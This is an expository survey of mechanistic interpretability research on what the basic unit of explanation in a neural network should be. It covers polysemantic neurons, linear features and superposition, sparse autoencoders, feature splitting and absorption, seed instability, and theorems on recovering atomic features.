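# The basic unit of explanation in mechanistic interpretability: features, circuits, parameters and scale-dependent descriptions

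## What a unit of explanation is, and why neurons did not serve

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Training sets the constants in this arithmetic, so no programmer can say how the finished network arrives at its answers. Explaining the network requires taking it apart, and researchers disagree about what the parts are. An account's unit of explanation is the kind of part it treats as primary and builds everything else from.

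Single neurons were the obvious first candidate for the unit of explanation, but directions in the space of a network's activations largely replaced them. Researchers have since proposed curved structures in that space, circuits of connected components, pieces of the network's weights, and descriptions that change with the level of detail.

The argument for having a unit of explanation comes from an analogy with software. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compared a trained network to a compiled program whose source code is lost. Nobody can understand such a program by tabulating its output for every input, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. A reverse engineer instead divides the program's memory into variables and works out what each one represents. The line "y = x + 5" is meaningless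 unless you know what x and y are. A network's activations correspond to the program's memory, and Olah concluded that researchers must split them into pieces that can be understood independently. The argument shows that some unit is necessary, but not which one.

### The parts a transformer comes with

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, with d typically in the thousands. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Training sets the network's weights, or parameters, which then stay constant. The activations are the numbers the network computes with those weights for each input.

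Each layer contains an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Neither block replaces the vector h that it receives. Each adds something to it:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the blocks so far have added, apart from rescaling by a normalisation step. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can ask what each block contributed.

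The attention block moves information between positions in the text, using several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head scores that token and every earlier one, converts the scores into fractions that add up to one, and adds transformed copies of those tokens' vectors, weighted by those fractions. The MLP works on one position at a time and computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. W₁ turns the vector h into a longer list of numbers, a simple non-linear function σ acts on each number separately, and W₂ brings the result back to d numbers. The classic choice of σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of the long list between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

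If we rotated the residual stream and undid the rotation in the weights that read from it, every coordinate would change but the network would behave identically. This doesn't work for the neurons inside the MLP, because σ acts on each one separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls coordinates like these neurons a privileged basis. The architecture encourages meanings to align with them but doesn't guarantee that they will.

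### Neurons with several meanings

Neurons have several advantages as units of explanation. They are part of the network rather than something the researcher invented, and they are finite in number. Some also have a clear meaning. For example, close study has found that some neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 reliably detect curves.

Many other neurons have no single meaning. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the causal condition that changing the neuron's activation must influence the behaviour associated with each concept. Without that condition, a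 response with no effect on behaviour would count as a second meaning.

Polysemanticity makes neurons poor units of explanation because we cannot tell what the network has detected from one neuron's activity without also knowing the activity of the others. Using groups of neurons instead does not help much. N neurons form 2ᴺ possible groups, too many to check, and if a concept corresponds to a weighted mixture of neurons, any group that contains the mixture also contains parts of other concepts.

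Neurons may be better units than their reputation suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that control whether Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, continues a phrase such as "The parents" with "are" or "is". Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, after W₂, where the coordinates are not privileged. Using the neurons themselves made the sets about a hundred times smaller. With a better method for scoring each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons accounted for the behaviour almost perfectly. Sparse autoencoders, the standard tool for finding directions, gave no smaller sets on the same tasks. In a separate test, where the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons corresponded to individual steps, and changing them changed the answer.

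This weakens one complaint about neurons, that too many of them take part in any one behaviour. It does less to answer the other, because a neuron can be one of the 200 that matter for verb agreement and still do something unrelated on the next input.

### Features as directions

If no single neuron represents a concept, a fixed combination of many neurons may represent it. Such a combination is a direction in activation space, the d-dimensional space in which each possible list of activations is a point. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and most researchers assume that each feature has its own direction. The stronger the feature, the further the activations move along that direction.

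The linear representation hypothesis makes this precise. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state it as

f(x) = Az(x)

where x is a text and f(x) is the vector of activations that it produces. The matrix A has one column for each of M features, and column aᵢ is the direction of feature i. The vector z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present. Its entries are never negative, and at most K of them differ from zero, a property called K-sparsity. Written out, f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M. For a headline about a Wimbledon final, the entries for tennis, for each player and for a championship match would be positive, and nearly all the rest would be zero. Deciding whether a text mentions tennis may take complicated non-linear computation. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

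The formula depends on knowing what counts as a feature, and nobody has a satisfying definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first, any function of the input, includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, any property that humans understand, excludes properties that a network has discovered but people have not. They used the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression, including curves and surfaces.

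They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version, in which this is true of only some concepts. The evidence favours the weak version. Simple linear classifiers can read many properties from a network's activations, and adding a direction to the activations often changes behaviour in the expected way, but some well-documented representations are not linear.

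### Superposition

In the formula above, M is far larger than d, so a network would have to store more features than it has dimensions. It can do so by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition.

The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane, represented by arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart: a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2) and a₃ = (−½, −√3/2). The dot product of any two different arrows is cos 120° = −0.5. We read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's arrow and applying a ReLU.

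| Strengths of features 1, 2, 3 | Raw readouts | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the overlaps produce two false readings of −0.5, which the ReLU removes, so the feature is recovered perfectly. When two are active at full strength, each reads 0.5, so the readout has the right features at the wrong strengths. If the second feature is less than half as strong as the first, it disappears from the readout, and if all three are equally active, they cancel out. The scheme is useful only if features seldom occur together.

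Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce such arrangements. Their toy model takes a list x of n invented features, each zero with probability S and otherwise between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and the network reconstructs it as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a learned offset. Training minimises Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Other runs produced triangles and tetrahedra.

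The same network without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions. Its loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The first term falls as more features get a direction of full length. The second, called interference, rises whenever two directions overlap, and without a ReLU it always outweighs the gain from an extra feature. The ReLU changes this balance because a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is active, as in the first row of the table. A negative offset b can push small positive overlaps below zero, so the ReLU removes those too. The best arrangement changes abruptly, like a phase transition in physics. With two features and one dimension, for example, it jumps from ignoring one feature to storing both in opposite directions.

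Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, largely settled how far this scales for features that are read with dot products. Suppose that at most k of m features are active at once, each with strength at most one, and that an error of ε in each reading is acceptable. If every pair of feature directions has a dot product below ε/k in size, the interference from k active features adds up to no more than ε. Random directions meet this condition once the number of dimensions, d, is of the order of k² log m, so for a given k the number of storable features grows exponentially with d. They also proved that d must be at least of the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), which leaves little room for improvement.

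A non-linear decoder needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. In the plane, for example, once the decoder has identified features 1 and 2 as the only active ones, it can solve two equations for two unknowns and recover the strengths 1 and 1, where the dot products gave 0.5 and 0.5. So a network might represent features linearly without making them linearly accessible to its next layer.

Garg and colleagues also distinguish the direction a feature adds to the activations (its representation direction) from the direction that best reads it out (its readout direction). The distinction matters for identifying a feature because the two directions may differ. Accurate reading requires each feature's readout direction to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation directions, but two representation directions may lie close together without harm.

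All this shows that superposition is possible and efficient, but it is less certain whether large language models rely on it. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over from their toy model to real networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for every feature. So polysemantic neurons, which superposition predicts, can also have other causes.

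### How sparse autoencoders look for directions

A researcher who accepts the hypothesis still has to find A from the activations alone. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 directions, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

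An SAE computes z = ReLU(Eh + b) from an activation vector h and then reconstructs h as Dz. The columns of D are the candidate directions, and there are more of them than h has dimensions. Training adjusts E, b and D to minimise, on average over many activations,

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which falls as the chosen directions account for more of the activation. This term alone would not determine which directions to use, because with more directions than dimensions, h can be reconstructed exactly in infinitely many ways. The second term adds up the sizes of the entries of z and so favours reconstructions that use few directions. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity.

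Ideally, the penalty would count the non-zero entries of z. But that count stays constant under small changes and then jumps, so gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, cannot use it. The substitute penalty has two side effects. An SAE could lower it by making z small and the columns of D long, without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually fix the columns at length one. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features. If a single direction fits perfectly and its true strength is s, the SAE minimises (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9. Newer designs avoid this, for instance by keeping the k largest entries of z, setting the rest to zero and dropping the penalty.

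Neither term of the objective measures human understanding or how the network later uses the activations. Anthropic called the learned directions "features", but *latent* is a more neutral word, since a learned direction may not match a feature of the network. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn partly different latents.

### Testing whether a part matters

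A latent, a neuron or a whole layer can correlate with a concept without influencing the output. Probes, which are classifiers trained to predict some property from activations, have a similar limit. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore have to intervene on the network to establish a causal role.

Ablation means removing or weakening a component of the network and measuring how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, which may put the network into a state that no real input produces. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the network on a second input, records the component's activation, and inserts that value while the network processes the first input. For example, "The parents" should be followed by "are",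 and "The parent" by "is". The researcher measures the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". If inserting a component's activation from the singular run into the plural run lowers this logit difference, the component carries information about grammatical number. The change in the logit difference between the normal run and the altered run is the component's indirect effect.

Interventions can mislead. After researchers remove an attention head, other heads sometimes compensate, so a head that mattered appears unimportant. Superposition can also make ablations misleading, as the three arrows show. With features 1 and 2 both active, the activation vector is (½, √3/2). Erasing everything along a₁ leaves (0, √3/2), which raises the readout of feature 2 from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the erasure targeted only feature 1. If feature 1 had been absent, the readout would have been 1, so erasing its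 direction is not equivalent to removing the feature.

### What people ask of a unit

Researchers want several things from a unit of explanation, but seldom list them together. Some of these requirements concern the decomposition itself. It should be unique, so that two people who take apart the same network find the same parts. It should be complete, leaving nothing unexplained. And its parts should be indivisible. Parts that met all three requirements would be canonical units. Neurons meet the first two, since the architecture defines them and together they make up the MLP's whole computation, but a neuron with four unrelated meanings is hardly indivisible in the relevant sense. An SAE leaves a reconstruction error, so its decomposition is incomplete.

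The remaining requirements are more practical. A unit should have a causal role, people should be able to understand it, and finding it should be feasible with available resources.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, organise the field around the choice of unit. They treat an explanation as a causal graph from input to output, and each unit as a mediator, a variable through which the input affects the output. They say a good set of mediators uses as little of the network as possible (sparsity), holds over a wide range of inputs (generality), explains the behaviour in question and little else (selectivity), and stays true to the original network (faithfulness). For explanations meant for people, they add human understandability, which they consider the hardest to measure. They then compare mediators from coarse to fine.

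| Mediator | How one searches for it | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers and blocks | Try each one | Few in number, broad in scope | Hard to interpret |
| Neurons and attention heads | Try each one, if the model is small enough | Native to the network | Often polysemantic |
| Multi-dimensional subspaces not aligned with neurons | Fit them to a hypothesis, using paired inputs | Capture concepts spread over many neurons | Fitting may introduce a concept that the network lacks |
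| Single directions not aligned with neurons | Train a probe or an SAE | Fine-grained and often readable | Depend on the training set-up, may be unfaithful |

No row meets every demand, because the demands conflict. For example, all the information in the network has to pass through each layer, so replacing a whole layer's activations with those from another input gives exactly the output that the other input would have given. The causal effect is as large as it could be, but the researcher learns nothing about how the layer works.

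Finer units take more computation to search. The language model Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 MLP neurons but only 234 coarser components, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Testing each unit exactly takes one model run per unit per input, and testing every combination of the 234 components would take about 10⁷⁰ runs. Researchers therefore often estimate effects from gradients. They multiply the slope of the output with respect to a unit by the change an exact test would make to that unit. This covers all the units in a single forward and backward pass, but the approximation is sometimes poor. Directions cannot all be tested one by one, because a space of two or more dimensions contains infinitely many.

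The conflict between readability and faithfulness is harder to resolve with more resources. Neurons and layers are faithful by construction. Directions are usually easier to read, but they come from an additional trained module, which can learn patterns the network does not use. Units that seem natural to people can also be the wrong ones. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first thought it tracked black and white pieces. Later work found that it represented the board as "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", so the label for each color switched every turn.

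Mueller and colleagues conclude that the best mediator depends on the purpose. They recommend fine-grained directions for explaining a behaviour without a prior hypothesis, multi-dimensional subspaces for testing an existing hypothesis, and neurons, heads or whole layers for finding a place to edit. This is sensible advice for choosing a tool, but some researchers who work on directions have the larger ambition of finding parts that belong to the network regardless of anyone's purpose. The criteria that matter for that goal are uniqueness, completeness and indivisibility.

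## Features as directions, and whether they are atoms

Much of the work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) goes beyond the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis by assuming that a network has a fixed stock of basic features, that each activation vector is a sum of a few of them, and that no basic feature is itself a sum of others. Such features would be atoms, and a full list of them would be canonical. Smith (2024), who was working on SAEs at Google DeepMind, argued against these assumptions in *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*. Smith also pointed out that some AI safety plans depend on them, because listing all of a model's features and checking each one makes sense only if such a list exists and covers the whole computation.

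SAEs trained on the same network often learn different features when they differ in size or random initialization. If atoms exist and SAEs find them, the learned features should not depend on either.

### Splitting, stitching and meta-SAEs

A larger SAE often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has one broad latent, which researchers call feature splitting. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers found a latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Splitting alone doesn't show that features aren't atoms, because the broad latent might have been a crude blend that the larger SAE separated. But it raises the question of whether a larger SAE adds information or only divides the same information differently.

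Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this with a method called SAE stitching. They used eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, for one layer of GPT-2 small. An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so they could add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one's sum and measure how the reconstruction error changed. If the error fell, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it rose, the smaller SAE already had that information and the sum now included it twice.

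Trying every combination of latents would take far too long. Leask and colleagues added them one at a time and found that cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions of length one) predicted the outcome fairly well. They called a latent in the larger SAE novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. They added the novel latents and swapped the reconstruction latents in groups, replacing the smaller SAE's versions with the larger SAE's. Repeating this took them from 768 latents to 12,288, and both adding and swapping lowered the error on average.

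The SAE with 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 has no similar latent. On text where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 22% higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's is 13% higher. Small SAEs are therefore incomplete, but this is only weak evidence against atoms, since a dictionary that is too small would have to leave some of them out. The swapped latents are stronger evidence, because some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, so the larger SAE had combined latents as well as splitting them.

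To find out what such latents consist of, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the dictionary of another SAE. This meta-SAE expressed each of the 49,152 directions that a GPT-2 SAE had learned as a sum of about four meta-latents from a list of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked that latent's own description out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

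Many latents in large SAEs can therefore be divided, but it is less clear how completely. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and part of the rest could be a component specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and advised researchers to choose an SAE size that suits the task.

### Why sparsity favours absorption

Sometimes a larger SAE still has the broad latent, but that latent is inactive on some inputs it would be expected to cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that seem to track the first letter of a word, mostly in Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE, a latent is active on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a separate latent for that word is active instead.

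The "short" latent also supplies the missing information. It is only about a fifth as similar as the main latent to the direction of a linear probe trained to detect an initial S, but it is about five times as strongly active, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating it affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than ablating any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from it before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. They call this feature absorption, and found it in every language-model SAE they tested, more often in wider and sparser ones. A researcher is unlikely to notice it by reading texts on which the "starts with S" latent is active, because the failures all occur in texts where that latent is inactive.

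A small calculation shows the cause. If "animal" and "dog" are perpendicular directions of length one, a and d, and every dog is an animal, then the activation vector for a dog is a + d. An SAE with one latent for each direction activates each latent at strength 1 to represent this vector, for a total activation of 2. Replacing the "dog" latent with a merged one, m = (a + d)/√2, which also has length one, reduces the total to about 1.41, because a + d = √2 m.

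| Activation vector | Cost with latents a and d | Cost with latents a and m |
|---|---|---|
| Animal other than a dog: a | 1 | 1 |
| Dog: a + d | 2 | 1.41 |
| Dog that is not an animal: d | 1 | No exact code |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every real input perfectly, but the merged one has a lower sparsity penalty whenever a dog appears. Its penalty is also lower if we count active latents instead of adding up their strengths, because it uses one latent for a dog instead of two. The result is an "animal" latent that is active for cats and horses but not for dogs.

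The last row shows why absorption depends on a hierarchy. To code d alone with the merged dictionary, the SAE would need √2 m − a, but its strengths cannot be negative. Its best approximation is m at strength 0.71, which leaves half of the squared length unexplained. So if "dog" often occurred without "animal", reconstruction error would favor keeping the two separate.

Chanin and colleagues saw the same thing in a toy experiment with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 did not activate when feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features. The meta-SAE results fit this pattern, since a meta-SAE would decompose an Einstein latent that had absorbed "scientist"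 and "famous person" into those features.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived a general result from this pressure. The analysis keeps the SAE's objective, with its penalty on total strength and a learned offset b added to each reconstruction, but leaves out the encoder. The directions, still of length one, and the non-negative strengths can then take whatever values minimise the objective. At an optimum, no small change can lower the objective, and this restricts which latents can appear together.

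For two latents that are each sometimes off, let θ be the angle between their directions, z₂ the strength of latent 2 and μ₂ its average strength. The restriction is that −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of z₂/μ₂ − 1 on inputs where latent 1 is off. If the latents are independent, latent 2 covers its whole range on those inputs, so z₂/μ₂ − 1 runs from −1 to some large positive number and almost any angle is allowed.

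Now let latent 1 be "animal" and latent 2 be "dog". Whenever "animal" is off, "dog" is off too, so z₂/μ₂ − 1 = −1. The condition becomes cos θ = 1, so the two directions must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain separate latents for a parent and for a child that never occurs without it.

We can see why by tilting the "dog" direction slightly towards "animal", to (d + εa)/√(1 + ε²). The strength of "animal" needed to reconstruct a dog then falls from 1 to 1 − ε, while the strength of the tilted latent rises only to √(1 + ε²), or roughly 1 + ε²/2, so the total drops by almost ε. As the tilt increases, the total falls steadily from 2 in the readable dictionary to 1.41 in the absorbed one, where ε = 1 and the "animal" latent is inactive on dogs.

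Splitting and absorption both satisfy the condition by making the latents mutually exclusive. Splitting replaces the "animal" latent with one for each kind of animal. Absorption keeps the "animal" latent but restricts it to animals that have no latent of their own. So an SAE without a latent for all animals is no evidence that the network lacks the general concept, because the training objective would remove that latent even if the network had the concept.

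Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. Among about 3,700 active latents, or 14 million pairs, Dorrell found no violations on the kind of text used to train the SAE. Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers, French and German text, or computer code.

The same analysis shows where splitting ends. If two latents are active on an input, a single latent pointing from the offset b to that input would reconstruct it with a smaller penalty, because two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. With enough latents available, the best dictionary therefore uses a single latent for each input, shared only with inputs that lie in the same direction from b. The exceptions are inputs so close to b that coding them would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error.

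One-dimensional data show how this works, because at most two rays leave any point on a line. This explains why, in real SAEs, properties present in a large share of text tend to appear as pairs of latents pointing in opposite directions. The objective alone is enough to produce such pairs. In higher dimensions the number of rays can approach the number of inputs, at which point the dictionary becomes a catalogue of the data. Smith compares this to a Borges character who gives every number its own name and so has no number system.

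These results are about optimal dictionaries, which training may not find. Alexis D. (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, fitted 200 SAEs to invented features, some nested inside others. None of the SAEs recovered the true features or merged them. Every run reached nearly perfect reconstruction with the wrong directions, which typically had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 to the closest true feature. About ten times too many latents were active, and another 3,300 fits behaved the same way. So the arithmetic describes a real pressure on SAEs, but it isn't enough to predict what a particular training run will produce.

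### Different seeds, different latents

A number called the seed determines the random weights an SAE starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. Latents have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs requires first pairing up their latents. They computed the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the directions the encoder reads and once for those the decoder writes. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

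Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. Two with about 33,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a much smaller open model, shared 42%. Even across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run. Many of these unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest counterpart in another SAE did something else. A clear interpretation therefore doesn't mean that a latent will appear in another run.

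The overlap depends heavily on how the SAE was trained. It fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with the penalty on total strength than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number k of latents active, and it fell as k increased. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a very large drop as k rose on Pythia-70m. After a billion tokens of training, the share of latents with a match in both of the other runs was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256. The activation vectors there have 512 dimensions, so 256 active latents is hardly a sparse description, and most latents at that setting were rarely or never active.

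Some of the disagreement comes from short training or a badly chosen k. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the rest in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in other runs. The average was about 75%, but few latents were close to it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

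The unstable latents matter less. They are active less often, and many respond to surface details such as word fragments. Removing them barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for their less frequent activation. Their individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered largely the same region of activation space. You can describe a plane with many pairs of axes, and these SAEs seem to have learned different axes for the same space. If so, seed dependence is an argument against treating the individual directions as units, but the space they span could still be a unit.

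### The case for atoms

Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs vary and argue that atoms would produce much of this variation. They start from the formula f(x) = Az(x), where at most K of the M feature directions are active at once, and prove that this description is unique under two assumptions.

One assumption about the directions is that, for any list of strengths v with at most 2K non-zero entries, the vector Av has length at least γ‖v‖, where γ is a fixed positive number. This ensures that the features can always be recovered from the activations. If two different codes with K active features gave the same activation vector, their difference would have at most 2K non-zero entries and A would map it to zero, which the assumption rules out.

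The other assumption, richness, is that every set of K features occurs together somewhere in the data. Their strengths must also vary enough that the combinations don't all fall into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices.

Now suppose that another dictionary, with m directions and at most k active, also describes the activations exactly and meets the condition on directions. Peng and colleagues proved that it must be the same dictionary in a different order if any one of these holds:

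- m = M and k = K
- k < K
- m < M and k < 2K

So no exact description can use fewer active features than the atoms do, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many.

The theorem depends heavily on the data being rich. In an example from Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, a network represents coloured shapes with directions for "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", two of which are active for each object. A dictionary of four merged latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", is no larger and describes every object with a single active latent. This does not contradict the theorem, because blue and red never occur together and, if every colour and shape has the same fixed strength, nothing else in the data distinguishes the two dictionaries. If blueness and squareness varied separately, the vectors for blue squares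 would fill a two-dimensional region, which a single direction could not cover.

Real text breaks the assumption in at least one way, because "dog" does not occur without "animal". Whether trained SAEs meet the condition on directions is also poorly understood, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which adds that the usual encoder may be too simple to find the codes that such theorems describe.

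The theorem about exact dictionaries says little about ordinary SAEs, which are too small and only approximate. Peng and colleagues cover these with what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. Take any dictionary with m directions and K active at a time, whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It closely matches every atom for which

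pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. An atom has to be common compared with everything that doesn't fit into the dictionary. The result also requires each atom to occur sometimes without each of the others, and the strengths to spread over their whole range. As an SAE grows, it should keep the common atoms that it already has and add rarer ones.

The theorem's guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls off as 1/i², the number of atoms it guarantees will be recovered grows only as √m, where m is the number of latents. For 4,096 latents, that is on the order of 64 atoms. SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained on simulated data recovered a much larger share.

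They then tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained SAEs on the models' embeddings of 90 million texts, with 512 to 131,072 latents and with k rising from 32 to 128. The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will persist in all the larger ones. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions had a match with similarity 0.7 or more at every larger size.

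It also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the latents for atoms that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions matched across datasets. For comparison, Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Most pairs of datasets shared almost none of these directions, and no pair shared more than 15%.

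The remaining prediction is that a broad latent that splits into narrower ones as the SAE grows will come back once the SAE is large enough to hold both it and the narrower latents. Peng and colleagues tested this on hierarchies of word prefixes, places and biological species. On average, SAEs of the two largest sizes recovered every level best. The prefix "a" is an example of the predicted loss and return. The table gives the share of texts with each two-letter prefix that activated the SAE's general latent for "a".

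| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" activate on most of those texts instead, and each contains part of the "a" direction. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. They view both the polysemantic latents of small SAEs and the clusters of similar directions in larger ones as molecules that have not yet separated into atoms.

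Agreement between separately trained dictionaries is better evidence than the usual scores for SAEs, because it is harder to get by accident. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with random baselines on real language-model activations, and the baselines did as well on all the standard metrics. The theory also fits the results on seeds, since the latents that fail to reappear are mostly rare ones, which the recovery principle does not cover. But the percentages support the general picture more than the theorem. The constant C is unspecified, so no particular percentage follows from the theory, and it is hard to say what result would have refuted it.

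The choice of models also limits the conclusion. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, for uses such as search, where texts with similar vectors count as similar. That vector is the network's output, so no later layer reads it. A language model's residual stream also holds intermediate results that later layers read and change, and a dictionary that suits an embedding model's output may not suit those. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next test. Much of the evidence on absorption and seeds comes from inside language models, so the two sets of results aren't yet directly comparable.

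### Can a parent and a child coexist?

Dorrell proved that an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a parent feature and its child, and found no such pair among the 14 million pairs in the GPT-2 SAE. Peng and colleagues proved that large dictionaries recover both. They used correlations between activations to extract 114,762 parent-child pairs from their largest Gemini SAE, some of which form chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns.

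The proofs are compatible because they concern different objectives. Dorrell's objective penalizes every unit of activation, so the penalty for coding a dog as "animal" plus "dog" is 2, compared with 1.41 for the merged latent. Peng and colleagues fix the number of active latents at K and add no penalty for using them, so only the reconstruction error matters as long as both latents fit within K.

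Their example is a family with a parent "pet" and children "dog" and "cat". With one latent, the best choice is roughly "pet" with a little of each child mixed in. With two, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general latent disappears. With three, the SAE can have separate latents for "pet", "dog" and "cat", which reconstruct better than the merged ones if the strength of "pet" varies independently of the strength of "dog". Under a penalty on total strength, a third latent would not fully restore the separate "pet" latent, because tilting the child latents towards "pet" would still reduce total activation.

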